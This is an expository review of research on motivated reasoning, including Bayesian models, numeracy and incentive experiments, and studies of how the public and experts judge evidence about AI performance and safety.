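# Motivated reasoning among experts judging evidence on AI capability and safety

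## What motivated reasoning is, and how it differs from honest disagreement

Motivated reasoning means weighing evidence in a way that favours a conclusion one wants, usually without being aware of it. Psychologists have studied it since the 1950s, mostly in students and members of the public who read health warnings, research summaries or political claims. It may also affect experts who assess artificial intelligence (AI) for a living. They judge capability (what an AI system can do) and safety (how much harm it might cause), often from thin evidence, such as a test score of uncertain relevance, a laboratory demonstration or an argument about systems that nobody has built yet. Many of them also stand to gain or lose by the answer. Training might protect them by helping them recognise weak studies, but it might also make the bias worse by helping them find fault with almost any study whose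 result is unwelcome.

### Kunda's account

The psychologist Ziva Kunda set out the best-known account in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990). She faced a criticism from the 1970s, when several psychologists had argued that they could explain every supposed case of motivated reasoning without appealing to motives. People who drew flattering conclusions about themselves might simply have found those conclusions more plausible, given what they already believed.

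Kunda described how two kinds of goal can change a person's reasoning. People with an accuracy goal want to reach the correct conclusion, whatever it is, so they use the beliefs and methods they consider most appropriate. A directional goal is the wish to reach a particular conclusion, and it draws people towards the beliefs and methods most likely to produce it. Someone reading evidence on a subject they care about probably has both goals at once.

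Accuracy goals help, within limits. People who expect to justify their judgements to others rely less on first impressions and arbitrary starting figures. In experiments by Philip Tetlock that Kunda reviews, telling participants that they would have to defend their view helped only if they were told before they saw the evidence. Thinking harder can also add errors. In a later experiment, participants who expected to explain themselves were more likely to let uninformative details about a person weaken a prediction, apparently because they processed those details more thoroughly.

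Even people with directional goals cannot believe whatever they like. They try to build a case that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and they adopt the conclusion they want only if they can find enough support for it. For example, a student who hopes to do well at university may recall her past successes more readily than her failures, and may construct a theory of why her temperament suits academic work. She feels objective because she does not notice that she has searched only part of what she knows. If the evidence against her conclusion is strong enough, she will usually abandon it. This suggests that the bias is strongest when the evidence is ambiguous and the reader can raise many reasonable objections, as when an expert reads an early result on AI.

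Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) gave supporters and opponents of capital punishment two studies with different methods, one concluding that executions deter crime and the other that they do not. Participants found more fault with the study that contradicted their view, citing small samples or missing controls, and afterwards the two groups' attitudes were further apart than before. The result is hard to interpret because, as Kunda points out, the researchers had chosen people who already disagreed. An opponent of the death penalty might have criticised the pro-deterrence study because its result seemed improbable, rather than because they wanted it to be wrong.

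Kunda (1987) tried to separate the effect of personal stake from that of prior belief. Participants read an article claiming that caffeine endangers women's health. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found it less convincing than women who consumed little, but only when the article described the risk as serious. Among men, who presumably held the same prior beliefs about caffeine, consumption made no such difference. Doubt therefore followed personal stake more closely than prior belief. In a follow-up by Sherman and Kunda (1989), readers threatened by an article rated its methods as less sound than other readers did, yet they still distinguished the strong parts of the method from the weak ones, so a person can read evidence carefully and still be biased.

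### Where the bias can enter

An expert's opinion on AI is the product of many small decisions, and a wish can affect any of them:

- The expert decides which papers, demonstrations and test records to look at, and when to stop looking.
- Having found a result, the expert decides how closely to check it. A welcome result may get a quick read and an unwelcome one a hunt for flaws.
- Then there is the choice of frame. Someone who lists six things that must all go wrong before a catastrophe, and gives each a 70% chance, multiplies them and arrives at a risk of about 12%. Someone who lists six things that must all go right to avoid one, again at 70% each, arrives at a risk of about 88%.
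- Memory supplies the counterarguments that come to mind months later, and it may supply the convenient ones first.
- No one can check everything, so experts rely on each other. Whose opinion counts is itself a judgement, and it is easy to rate a colleague as sound because the colleague agrees.

Small biases can compound. Suppose a reader favours the preferred answer by a factor of 1.2 at each of these five points. If the biases all push the same way and multiply, the combined factor is about 2.5, enough to turn an even chance into 71%. The figure of 1.2 is only an illustration, and real biases may partly cancel, but compounding could make the bias in a considered opinion larger than the modest bias measured in a single laboratory task.

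### What AI experts have at stake

In this report, a commitment is anything that gives an expert a stake in a conclusion. Staff at AI developers draw salaries and often hold equity, so a finding that delays a product costs them money. AI safety researchers may depend on funders who consider the danger grave, and many of their friends and colleagues share that view. A researcher who came to doubt it would risk both their funding and those relationships.

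Academics have less obvious stakes. A professor who has spent twenty years on one approach to machine intelligence has a reputation that depends on it, so evidence that a rival approach works is unwelcome, whatever it implies about danger. People who have taken public positions on policy also have a stake, because someone who has signed an open letter for regulation, or testified against it, would have to admit a public mistake to change sides. None of these stakes proves bias, but they mean that nobody in the debate can treat motivated reasoning as a problem only the other side has.

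### Why disagreement proves nothing

Two informed people can reason honestly about the same result and come away further apart, so their divergence does not by itself show bias. Suppose the claim is that a new AI model can carry out a certain kind of cyberattack without human help. Before seeing new evidence, a sceptical expert gives the claim a probability of 5% and a worried expert gives it 60%. These probabilities are their priors. A test result then arrives that is three times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false, which means its likelihood ratio is 3.

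The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities, multiplies the odds before the evidence by the likelihood ratio to get the odds after it. The sceptic starts with odds of 0.05/0.95, or about 0.053. Multiplying by the likelihood ratio of 3 gives 0.158, which is a probability of 13.6%. The worried expert starts at 0.60/0.40, or 1.5, and moves to 4.5, a probability of 81.8%. Both have updated correctly and by the same factor, yet the gap between their probabilities has grown from 55 percentage points to 68.

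The sceptic may still think the claim false without being biased. In *Key Insight*, Kahan, a legal scholar who studies political disagreement, criticises experiments that treat a failure to change one's mind as a sign of bias. A person may give contrary evidence its full weight and become less confident, but stay on the same side. Or the person may have seen equivalent evidence before the experiment, in which case it deserves no further weight.

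### Adding a motive

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication in Bayes' rule into addition, and this leaves a natural place for a motive:

log posterior odds = log prior odds + log likelihood ratio + motive term

The economist Michael Thaler uses an equation of this form in *The Fake News Effect* (2022). His motive term multiplies how much more attractive one answer is than the other by how susceptible the reader is to that attraction. A perfectly Bayesian reader has zero susceptibility, so the term disappears. A biased reader acts as though they had received an extra piece of evidence for whatever they would like to be true.

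Suppose the sceptical expert works for the model's developer and would prefer the claim to be false, with a motive term of −0.69 in natural logarithms. This halves the effective likelihood ratio from 3 to 1.5, so the sceptic ends at 7.3% instead of the 13.6% that honest updating would give. A term of −1.10 cancels the evidence, and the sceptic stays at 5%. With an even stronger motive, the sceptic would become more confident that the model is harmless after seeing evidence that it is not. The worried expert may also have a motive, in the opposite direction. A term of +0.69 would bring that expert to 90% on the same result, 83 points above the sceptic's 7.3%.

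One biased reading does limited damage. The trouble comes when the reader applies the same discount to each new result, as in this calculation for a run of independent results that all have a likelihood ratio of 3:

| Results seen | Sceptic, no motive | Worried expert, no motive | Sceptic with a motive of −0.69 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 60% | 5% |
| 1 | 13.6% | 81.8% | 7.3% |
| 2 | 32.1% | 93.1% | 10.6% |
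| 3 | 58.7% | 97.6% | 15.1% |
| 4 | 81.0% | 99.2% | 21.0% |

The two honest experts move apart at first and then converge. The biased sceptic also moves in the right direction but needs eleven results to get as far as the honest sceptic gets with four. On a subject where strong results come slowly, the seven extra results could take years to arrive.

Kahan distinguishes motivated reasoning from confirmation bias, in which people credit evidence because it fits what they already believe. Their prior determines the likelihood ratio they assign to the evidence. In motivated reasoning, an outside goal determines that ratio and may also have shaped the prior, so the two are easy to confuse. They are easier to tell apart on new questions. If nobody has a settled opinion about an unfamiliar kind of test, confirmation bias should have little effect, but people with opposite stakes should still read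 the result differently.

Outside such cases, a motive is very hard for an observer to detect. Someone who learns only that the sceptic ended at 7.3% cannot tell whether a wish influenced that figure. An honest expert could have reached it by starting at 2.6%, or by starting at 5% and sincerely judging the test to be weak, with a likelihood ratio of 1.5. *Directional motives and different priors are observationally equivalent* (Little, 2021) shows this generally for a standard model in which people have both accuracy and directional goals. Every motivated reasoner in the model has a "Fully Bayesian Equivalent", an imaginary person with a different prior and no motive, who would hold identical beliefs after any evidence. In that model, therefore, comparing how groups respond to information cannot help detect motive. Measuring the priors only partly solves the problem. *Does Partisanship or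 Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?* (Little and Nunnari, 2025) points out that one also has to know how strong the evidence was, and for most real evidence there is no agreed figure.

### Other reasons why experts differ

Besides different priors, a selection effect can innocently explain why groups disagree, because people with certain views choose to join certain groups. Someone who thinks advanced AI is likely to be catastrophic may refuse a job at a developer and take one at a safety organisation. A survey would then show that developers' staff worry less, even if their jobs had changed nobody's mind.

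Experts may also have different information. Company staff can use models before release and read internal test records that outsiders never see, so their confidence or alarm could come from what they know.

Trust is harder to classify. Thaler notes that Democrats and Republicans in the United States may learn different amounts from the same argument because they trust different broadcasters, which can be consistent with Bayes' rule. By the same logic, an academic who has seen developers publish careless tests has good reason to give the next one little weight. But what the academic wanted to believe may have affected how much carelessness they noticed, so trust can be a reasonable basis for discounting evidence and can also conceal bias.

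Motivated reasoning affects what a person sincerely thinks, so it differs from strategic statements, in which a company's spokesperson or a campaigner publicly says something other than what they believe. Such statements may be dishonest or merely part of the job. Letting people answer anonymously, or paying them for correct answers, can help distinguish the two.

### The sign problem

Motive stories are also weak because the same stake can be used to explain opposite conclusions, which is especially troublesome in debates about AI. If a developer's employees say the risk is low, a critic can answer that they are protecting their product. If they say the risk is high, the critic can answer that they are advertising the product's power and their own importance. The critic can likewise say that safety researchers who report high risk are protecting their funding, and that those who report low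 risk are claiming credit for their own work. Each story sounds reasonable by itself, but the stake does not explain why someone reached one conclusion rather than the other.

In the equation, this leaves both the size and the sign of the motive term free. For any prior, any likelihood ratio short of certainty and any final belief, some value of the term will make the equation balance. The argument would also work just as well for nuclear war or climate change as for AI, which is a reason to be suspicious of it. A motive explanation becomes testable only when someone says in advance which way the stake should shift beliefs, and preferably what else should follow. One could predict, for example, that employees with more equity will discount unfavourable test results more heavily than colleagues with less, and that the difference will disappear when the results concern a product in which neither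 group has an interest. The explanation would be wrong if the data showed the opposite.

### Ways of measuring the bias

The easiest method is to ask developers' staff, academics and safety researchers the same question and compare their answers. This can show whether a supposed gap exists and how large it is, and statistical controls can rule out some explanations, such as age or field of study. But it can't show whether the gap comes from motive, selection, private information or different priors. Following the same people before and after they change jobs would be better because it holds the person constant, though people also learn new facts in a new job.

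Randomised designs go further by giving everyone the same evidence and changing one feature by chance, so that readers of the two versions do not differ systematically in background. *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning* (Tappin, Pennycook and Rand, 2020) describes the two usual forms. In outcome switching, all readers see the same methods, but some see a welcome conclusion and others an unwelcome one. Party cues attach a political label to the material. An AI version might attribute one test report to a developer for half the readers and to an outside institute for the rest. Because both groups read the same report, its quality cannot explain any difference in their ratings. But Tappin and colleagues warn that such designs often fail to isolate motive. A reader who thinks a conclusion improbable has some reason to suspect the method behind it, and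 a label can carry real information about reliability.

Little and Nunnari tested whether party labels distort how people read evidence. Bayesian readers should reach the same final belief whatever order the evidence comes in. If a label makes people want a particular conclusion and so distorts how they read later evidence, it should matter more when it comes first. In the first experiment, participants judged real American ballot propositions, and the researchers randomised the endorsers' party and when participants learned it. An endorsement from a participant's own party moved voting intentions more than twice as much as a reason in favour did. The order made no detectable difference, which is what one would expect from people who honestly take their party's support as a sign of a good policy. The large effect of endorsements is therefore not enough to show partisan bias.

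A cleaner approach is to randomise the commitment. Merola argues in *What Shapes Political Information Processing?* that a test can separate motive from priors only if the experimenter manipulates the motive, and that earlier studies had not yet done so cleanly. Little and Nunnari came close in their second experiment, which randomly assigned participants to argue for or against a proposition. When participants learned their side only after reading the information, those arguing in favour were about 7% more likely to say they would vote for it than those arguging against. When they knew their side from the start, the difference was nearly 12%. Because sides were assigned at random, selection and prior belief cannot explain the increase. Little and Nunnari tentatively suggest that motivated reasoning may be most common among people who spend their time arguing about politics, such as activists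 and politicians. Experts who debate AI in public might be in a similar position. An assigned debating position is still a weak substitute for years of salary and friendship, and experiments that randomly assign experts to a side that pays them come closer to those conditions.

Scored forecasts test experts' judgment without requiring anyone to decide how strong the evidence was. Experts give probabilities for events that will soon be settled, and the outcomes show whose forecasts were more accurate. If a group gives 30% to a set of events of which 60% occur, its forecasts were too low, whatever its priors were. Comparing experts with superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in scored tournaments, can also show whether specialist knowledge helped. Scores do not show why a group erred. Its members may have wanted the answer they gave or shared a mistaken theory,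 and a sensible method can score badly on a run of related events. The method also works only for questions that are settled in time, which excludes most long-range claims about catastrophe. And because people know they will be scored, forecasting may strengthen their accuracy goals and hide a bias that affects their other judgments.

Finally, one can compare an interested party's results with independent ones. Suppose a developer reports that its model fails a dangerous task, and an outside team finds that the same model succeeds. They can check whether they were measuring different things by running the same version of the model on the same tasks, with the same tools and time allowed. If the results still differed across many such comparisons, always in the developer's favour, the pattern would be unlikely to be chance. But the developer could as easily have deliberately selected which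 results to publish as sincerely misjudged the evidence, and the outside team may have a funder and a reputation of its own.

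## Does skill with numbers help? Experiments with politically charged data

Experts are usually better than the public at reading data, and that skill could either reduce motivated reasoning or make it worse. In *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government* (2017), Kahan, Peters and colleagues tested which it does in a study of 1,111 American adults.

Kahan and colleagues wanted to know why Americans go on disagreeing about risks when good evidence is easy to find. They favoured the hypothesis, called motivated numeracy, that people who are good with numbers use their skill selectively to defend their group's view, and so become more polarised on charged questions. Holding the group's view can be in a person's interest, because a citizen who breaks with friends over gun control may lose their trust, while being wrong about it has almost no effect on policy. The alternative explanation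 is that many people cannot follow the evidence, in which case the disagreement should shrink among those who can.

### One table, two stories

Each participant read about a fictional study and saw its results as four numbers. Some read about a skin cream trial, in which one group of patients with rashes used the cream and another group did not. One version of the table looked like this:

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
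|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use the cream | 107 | 21 |

Participants had to say whether people who used the cream were more likely to get better, or more likely to get worse, than people who did not.

Most people given such a table take one of two shortcuts. Some look only at the top row, see that 223 is much larger than 75, and conclude that the cream works. This ignores the untreated patients, who might have recovered just as often. Others compare 223 with 107 in the first column and reach the same conclusion, overlooking that more than twice as many people used the cream as did not.

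The right method is to compare proportions. Of the 298 people who used the cream, 223 got better, which is 74.8%. Of the 128 who did not use it, 107 got better, which is 83.6%. People who used the cream therefore did worse by almost nine percentage points. Kahan and colleagues chose the numbers so that both shortcuts would give the wrong answer.

Other participants saw the same four numbers in a story about gun control. A city government was deciding whether to ban people from carrying concealed handguns, and the table compared cities with and without such a ban. The columns showed how many cities had seen crime go up and how many had seen it go down. In both stories, the researchers swapped the column headings for some participants, which reversed the correct answer but left the arithmetic unchanged. One gun control table therefore showed that bans reduced crime, and the other showed that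 they increased it.

Participants also took a test of numeracy, the ability to understand and use quantitative information. Three of its nine word problems have an answer that comes to mind quickly but is wrong. The average score was 3.7.

### What the most numerate participants did

The task was hard. Across all versions, 59% of participants chose the wrong answer, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. On the skin cream tables, more numerate participants did better and politics made no difference. Even in the more numerate half of the sample, only 48% answered correctly, but among roughly the top tenth, 75% did. On the gun control tables, the figure for that top group fell to 57%.

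Kahan and colleagues then used a statistical model to compare people who answered three numeracy questions correctly with people who answered seven. Those who scored three were 25 percentage points more likely to read a gun control table correctly if its result suited their politics. The gap was 45 points for those who scored seven, so the more numerate people were more polarised.

The gap grew because numeracy helped mainly when the correct answer fit people's politics. Liberal Democrats with high numeracy scores were 32 percentage points more likely than those with low scores to see that a table showed bans reducing crime. For conservative Republicans, the gain was 21 points when the table showed bans increasing crime. When the correct answer conflicted with each group's politics, the gains were only 11 and 3 points, and neither was clearly different from zero.

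Kahan and colleagues suggest that people stop checking data once it seems to support the conclusion they want. A liberal Democrat who sees that crime rose in 223 cities with a ban and fell in only 75 will at first think the ban failed. She dislikes that conclusion, so she looks again, and if she is numerate she notices that crime rose in an even larger share of the cities without a ban. If the headings are swapped, so that crime fell in 223 cities with a ban and rose in 75, the ban seems to have worked, so she stops there and gets the answer wrong. A less numerate Democrat might be just as keen to defend the ban in the first case but cannot find the comparison that supports it.

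The estimates were imprecise. The 20-point difference between the two gaps had a margin of error of 16 points, so the true figure could have been as low as 4 or as high as 36. The top tenth of the sample contained only about 110 people, or roughly 14 for each combination of table and political camp, so the estimate for highly numerate people depends heavily on the statistical model. The small gains on uncongenial tables had margins of error of 16 and 20 points, so they do not prove that skill was useless there.

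Surprisingly, participants were about 26 points more likely to answer correctly when the table showed that bans increased crime, whatever their politics. Kahan and colleagues suggest that many people on both sides expected bans to fail. If so, participants' prior beliefs affected how they read the table, and numerate people might have been more polarised because they relied more on those beliefs.

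### Attempts to repeat the result

Kahan and Peters repeated the experiment in 2017 with 1,596 people and found the same pattern. Nurse and Grant (2019) also found it in *I'll See It When I Believe It*, which tested 504 Australians and replaced gun control with climate change.

In *Motivated numeracy and active reasoning in a Western European sample*, Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2020) gave 746 participants, recruited on an online platform with a British and Dutch filter, either the skin cream table or one about whether stricter border policy reduced radicalisation among immigrants. Participants read the border policy table more accurately when its result suited their political outlook, but the researchers found no sign that this bias was larger among the more numerate.

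This was a weak test of the effect of skill. Connor and colleagues ran out of money before reaching their planned 1,600 participants. Their numeracy test was also easy. One question asked how many people out of 1,000 would get a disease if the chance was 10%. The average score was 5.4 out of 7, so the test could not separate very numerate people from fairly numerate ones. People with above-average scores read 46% of the tables correctly, against 40% for the rest. Every participant also spent ten minutes researching the general topic online before seeing the table, and the study had no comparison group that skipped this step.

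Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) reported the largest test on a representative sample in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*. By their count, one independent team had replicated the numeracy result, six had failed to, and three had found mixed results. The mixed group includes a 2021 study by Persson and colleagues that was preregistered (they published their analysis plan before collecting data). The count is only a rough guide, since one of the six failures had just 55 participants. Counts also depend on which result is being counted. Connor and colleagues list four earlier successes, but at least one of those teams tested for bias towards congenial results without testing whether numeracy made it worse.

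Kahan and Peters responded to the failures by arguing that small convenience samples do not represent ordinary Americans. Stagnaro and colleagues therefore recruited 2,355 people from a panel built by random sampling of the US population, and one of the original researchers agreed beforehand that the panel was representative enough. The team preregistered the study and used the original four numbers. Each participant read about one of five issues: gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or taxation.

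Participants were 9.3 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when the result suited their politics, and about 6 points more likely when it matched what they already believed about the policy. Controlling for those beliefs reduced the political effect only slightly, to 8.1 points. Prior beliefs therefore do not seem to explain most of the bias, although survey answers measure them only roughly, so some of the remaining 8.1 points could still come from beliefs the survey missed.

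Numeracy did not make the bias worse. The same increase in numeracy was associated with a gain in accuracy of about 11 points on both congenial and uncongenial tables. The pattern resembled the original one only on taxation, where it could have been due to chance.

On gun control, the original topic, the pattern was, if anything, the opposite. Less numerate participants were 19 points more accurate when the result fit their views, compared with only 2 points for the more numerate. With fewer than 500 people on each issue, that difference could also be due to chance. Another possible explanation is that less numerate people more often have to guess because they can't work out the table, and they may well guess that the policy did what they expected.

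The study by Stagnaro and colleagues is better evidence than the original on whether skill with numbers makes the bias worse, because its sample was twice as large and it covered more issues. Its estimate of the effect was close to zero. It does not explain the earlier result. Kahan and colleagues collected their data in 2013 and Stagnaro and colleagues in 2022, and the gun control questions were not identical, so the effect could have been real under particular conditions. It could also have been an overestimate from a small group of highly numerate people.

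### Paying people to be accurate

People who give a wrong answer on these tables may not believe it. A supporter of gun control may see that the numbers count against a ban but give the opposite answer to support the cause or to show disbelief in the study. Khanna and Sood (2017), in *Motivated Responding in Studies of Factual Learning*, tried to separate such answers from misreadings. After the table had disappeared from the screen, they offered some participants ten cents for a correct answer, so the money could change what people reported but not how they had read the numbers.

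Among numerate opponents of concealed carry who were not offered money for a correct answer, 41% answered correctly when the result contradicted their view and 55% when it supported it. Among those offered ten cents, the figures were 57% and 53%, so the bias disappeared. Some of those not offered money had probably understood the unwelcome result but chosen not to report it, or had guessed in their own side's favour. Payment did not reduce the bias among supporters of concealed carry, which was 12 points without it and 14 points with it.

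Another study, with a broader sample and only tables whose results went against participants' views, gave a similar but weaker result. Payment raised accuracy from 26% to 33% among opponents and left it unchanged among supporters. When Khanna and Sood used a table about the minimum wage, payment appeared to reduce bias from 27 points to 16 among people who opposed a rise, though the drop could have been due to chance. People who favoured a rise were more accurate when the result went against them, which neither sincere bias nor loyal answering would predict.

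Khanna and Sood also found that people paid to report unwelcome results accurately showed more bias when rating the study's credibility. They accepted what the numbers showed but doubted the research behind them. This bias may matter more among experts than misreading a table. Specialists will rarely disagree about which of two percentages is larger, but they can easily disagree about whether a study was sound, and researchers can't pay people for judging that correctly without an agreed answer.

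Chung, Govindan and Pechenkina (2022), in *The effect of incentives on motivated numeracy amidst COVID-19*, tested 3,050 American adults on whether mask mandates reduced COVID-19 cases. They offered two-thirds of the participants a dollar for the right answer before showing them the table, so the offer could affect how carefully they read it. The offer made no difference to overall accuracy, which stayed at about 42%. By contrast, in two 2015 studies cited by Khanna and Sood, payments or appeals for accuracy cut partisan differences in reported facts by as much as half. The difference may lie in the task, since people may report a fact they already know more honestly when paid, but payment doesn't teach them to compare proportions.

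The results on numeracy were mixed. Without payment, the bias was 4 points among less numerate participants and 15 among more numerate ones, a difference that could have been due to chance. With payment, the less numerate showed almost no bias and the more numerate about 9 points, a statistically significant difference. The result for paid participants gives some support to motivated numeracy.

This support is fragile, however. Among unpaid participants, high scorers on the numeracy test were no more accurate overall than low scorers, so the test may not have measured the skill that the table required. Unpaid participants also showed a bias if they took the numeracy test after reading the table, but not if they took it first. Perhaps doing arithmetic first made them more careful. But Stagnaro and colleagues gave the test first and still found a clear bias, so order cannot be the full explanation.

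In an unplanned analysis, Chung and colleagues also found that paying people for accuracy greatly reduced the bias among conservatives but increased it among the more numerate liberals. Results from unplanned comparisons often fail to replicate, but Khanna and Sood also found that payment worked on one side of an issue and not the other. Paying for accuracy therefore does not reliably reduce bias, and its effect seems to depend on who is paid and what they are judging.

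### A message that should change nothing

In all these table experiments, a participant's prior beliefs could affect the answer. But Thaler designed an experiment in which an unbiased reader should not react to the evidence, whatever they believed beforehand.

Participants answered factual questions with numerical answers. For example, they were told that the American murder and manslaughter rate was 54 per million in 2008, before Barack Obama took office, and were asked for the rate in 2016. They gave a median guess, a number that they thought the true answer was equally likely to be above or below. They then received a message saying that the answer was above or below their guess. The message came either from a source that always told the truth or from one that always lied, and participants estimated the chance that it came from the truthful one.

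Suppose a participant guesses 60. By her own account, there is a 50% chance that the true rate is higher. A truthful source will say "greater" if the rate is above 60, and a lying source will say it if the rate is below 60, so she should give the message a probability of one half from either source. Its likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and she should trust the source exactly as much as before. The same holds if the message says "less".

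This depends on comparing the answer with the participant's own guess. Suppose instead that everyone learned whether the rate was above 54, and that a Republican thought this 80% likely. A truthful source would say "greater" with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.2, a likelihood ratio of 4. If he had thought both sources equally likely at first, then after hearing "greater" he should be 80% confident that the source is truthful. He would trust a congenial message more than an uncongenial one even without bias. This cannot explain such a difference in Thaler's experiment, because the message tells him only which side of his own midpoint the answer lies on, and he considers both sides equally likely.

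Thaler ran the experiment online in 2018 with about 1,000 Americans and nine political topics, and stated beforehand which answers each party's supporters would find attractive. That avoids the sign problem. Participants had a reason to be accurate because better guesses and judgements raised their chance of a $10 bonus.

On average, people rated messages that favoured their party 9 percentage points more likely to be truthful than messages that did not. The difference was statistically significant on eight of the nine topics and larger among stronger partisans. Trust in messages about neutral questions, such as the latitude of the centre of the United States, was between the two. Participants who could revise their guesses were also more likely to follow a message that favoured their party, so the bias affected their beliefs about the facts as well as their trust in the source.

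Participants even trusted false messages more than true ones on political topics, by 6 points. Thaler attributes this to earlier motivated reasoning, which had already pushed their guesses in the direction they preferred. A false message said the truth lay even further in that direction, while a true one said it lay back the other way.

One can convert the 9-point gap into the motive term from the earlier equation. Average trust across all political messages was 57%, with congenial messages at about 62% and uncongenial ones at about 53%. If those were one person's judgements, the motive would multiply the odds by about 1.2 for a congenial message and divide them by about 1.2 for an uncongenial one. That is a small bias, much weaker than the halving of the evidence in the earlier example of the sceptical employee. However, these people's jobs and money did not depend on their party being right,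 and they got only one message per question.

One weakness of the design is that participants might not understand what a median is. Another is that they might give a hasty first guess, then move towards their real, more partisan opinion on the next screen. Thaler found similar results among people whose guesses lay exactly midway between their upper and lower bounds, so misunderstanding is less likely to explain the results. People also spent about the same time on welcome and unwelcome messages, so they did not seem to be thinking harder about one kind. He repeated the experiment a year later with a new sample and a preregistered plan, and the main results held.

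The bias towards congenial results therefore has good support, both from a representative American sample after allowing for measured priors and from Thaler's experiment, where priors should not matter. The claim that skill with numbers makes the bias worse is doubtful, because the original estimate was imprecise and the best later test found no such effect. Thaler recorded education rather than numeracy, so his experiment cannot settle that question, but his more educated participants were about as biased as the rest.

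Skill did not remove the bias in the study by Stagnaro and colleagues. Numerate people were right more often on every kind of table, but the gap in accuracy between congenial and uncongenial results was as wide for them as for everyone else. If experts are like the numerate members of that sample, they will make fewer mistakes than the public, but their mistakes will still tend to favour their own side.

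## How people read data on AI performance, and how to test AI experts

Most of the tables in the numeracy experiments concerned issues that political parties had argued about for years. AI is a newer subject, and most people have no party line to follow on it. Hemesath and Tepe (2025), in *Motivated reasoning about artificial intelligence in public policy*, tested whether people misread data about AI in the same way. They ran two preregistered experiments on German adults from an online panel, with 1,692 participants in the first and 2,464 in the second.

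### AI and human clerks in one table

The first experiment was about parking permits for local residents. Participants read that a survey had asked recent applicants whether they were satisfied with how the town had processed their application. One version of the results looked like this:

| Who processed the application | Satisfied | Dissatisfied |
|---|---|---|
| Specialised clerks | 348 | 98 |
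| AI, fully automated | 202 | 41 |

The clerks satisfied 348 of their 446 applicants (78.0%), while the AI satisfied 202 of 243 (83.1%), so the AI did better even though the clerks had more satisfied applicants. Other participants saw the two rows of numbers swapped, so that the clerks did better. A control group saw the same numbers labelled "Municipality A" and "Municipality B", which gave them no reason to favour either row.

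In the second experiment, participants compared self-driving cars with conventional ones by the number of test drives that involved a dangerous failure. They also compared psychiatric experts with an AI program by how well each predicted which prisoners would not reoffend after early release.

All participants had first answered questions about their attitude to AI. These covered how useful or exciting they found it, whether they found it sinister, and its errors and unethical use. Hemesath and Tepe also asked whether the government should regulate AI more strictly. They counted a result as congenial if the AI did better and the participant liked AI, or if the human did better and the participant disliked AI.

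For parking permits, attitude to AI had a large effect on accuracy. Compared with the control group, participants whose attitude fitted the correct answer most closely were about 20 percentage points more likely to choose it, and those whose attitude conflicted with it most were more than 20 points less likely to choose it. Attitude made no difference in the control group, so the effect did not arise because people who liked AI were better at arithmetic. The effect was similarly strong for self-driving cars. For reoffending, people were less accurate when the result conflicted with their attitude, but no more accurate when it fitted. All these figures describe people at the two ends of the attitude scale, and the effect would be smaller for someone with mild views.

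People's preference for regulation had no clear effect on how accurately they read the data on parking permits, and a doubtful effect for cars. On reoffending, it reduced accuracy by up to 15 points when the result went against their preference. But Hemesath and Tepe measured this preference poorly. Answers to their regulation questions were so inconsistent that they used only one question in the main analysis. When they tried another, about whether individuals should judge AI's benefits and drawbacks for themselves, the effects were stronger. It is therefore too early to say that views on regulation rarely bias people, and many AI experts have taken public positions on regulation.

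The experiments had other weaknesses. Participants were members of the public reading invented data about systems they had no part in building or testing. Hemesath and Tepe also dropped a fourth case, about AI that detects tumours, because they had accidentally reversed the values and labels in two tables. They found no substantial difference in bias between education levels, though more educated people were more accurate overall. Stagnaro and colleagues found something similar for numeracy, but Hemesath and Tepe's samples were too small for a sensitive test.

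### Wanting an answer and expecting it

The attitude questions measured expectations as well as wishes. Someone who thinks AI makes a lot of errors will expect the clerks to do better, whatever they would like to be true. Only 52% of answers in the parking experiment were correct, which is close to guessing, and people who guess may reasonably choose the side they expected to do better. The control group had no such expectation to guide them. Guessing based on expectations rather than wishes could therefore produce much of the pattern, and Hemesath and Tepe did not ask participants beforehand how well they expected each side to do.

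Liu and Moore (2025), in *Intuitive judgements towards artificial intelligence verdicts of moral transgressions*, found that participants trusted an AI more and thought it fairer when its conclusion suited their politics, even after allowing for their general attitude to AI. In three preregistered studies, 804 participants read about AI systems that had noticed an unusual pattern in someone's decisions. In one story, a loan manager was rejecting same-sex couples unusually often. In another, a judge was ruling against companies in pollution cases more often than average.

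*Algorithm Aversion is Motivated*, an ERIM seminar abstract, reports that liberals found AI policy advisers more impartial when the existing policy was conservative, and conservatives found them more impartial when it was liberal. Apparently, people welcomed AI where it might overturn a policy they disliked. They did not judge academics or consultants this way.

These studies suggest that members of the public judge AI partly by whether they like its conclusions. The studies do not show how specialists read technical reports on what a model can do.

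### How experts respond to labels

Hemesath and Tepe suggest attributing the same data to different sources, such as an independent scientific body or a partisan think tank. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published such an experiment on AI researchers, developers' staff or AI policy specialists.

In one of the nearest studies, *Label Over Logic?* (2026), participants with a lot of AI experience still judged an online comment differently depending on whether it was labelled as written by a person or an AI. But the comments were not evidence about AI performance. In another, the survey behind LSE's *In shaping AI policy stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024), US state legislators did read material about AI, but different groups read different content.

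Peer review at computer science conferences also provides some evidence. *Double-Anonymous Review for Robotics* (2024) reports that when ICLR, a large machine learning conference, began hiding authors' names from reviewers, the scores of the most prestigious authors fell significantly. It also describes a controlled experiment at a 2017 conference on web search, which concluded that reviewers use authors' names and institutions when they can see them. AI researchers therefore seem to respond to labels. But a well-known name is some evidence of quality, and these reviewers had no obvious stake in the result.

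Experiments in other professions show that a label can change how experts judge a statement, but that the effect is hard to interpret. In *Who Said or What Said?*, Javdani and Chang showed 2,425 economists statements by prominent economists and randomly varied the name attached to each. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Ideological bias and argument from authority among economists* (2019), participants agreed less when a statement was attributed to someone outside the mainstream or to no one.

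Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues (2012), in *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures*, gave American doctors summaries of invented drug trials. They varied how rigorous each trial was and whether the summary named a drug company, a public agency or no funder. Doctors were less willing to believe company-funded trials, even large, well-designed ones, as the Petrie-Flom Center (2012) notes. But the doctors knew that the study was about funding, as NEJM's *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012) points out, and may have tried to look sceptical.

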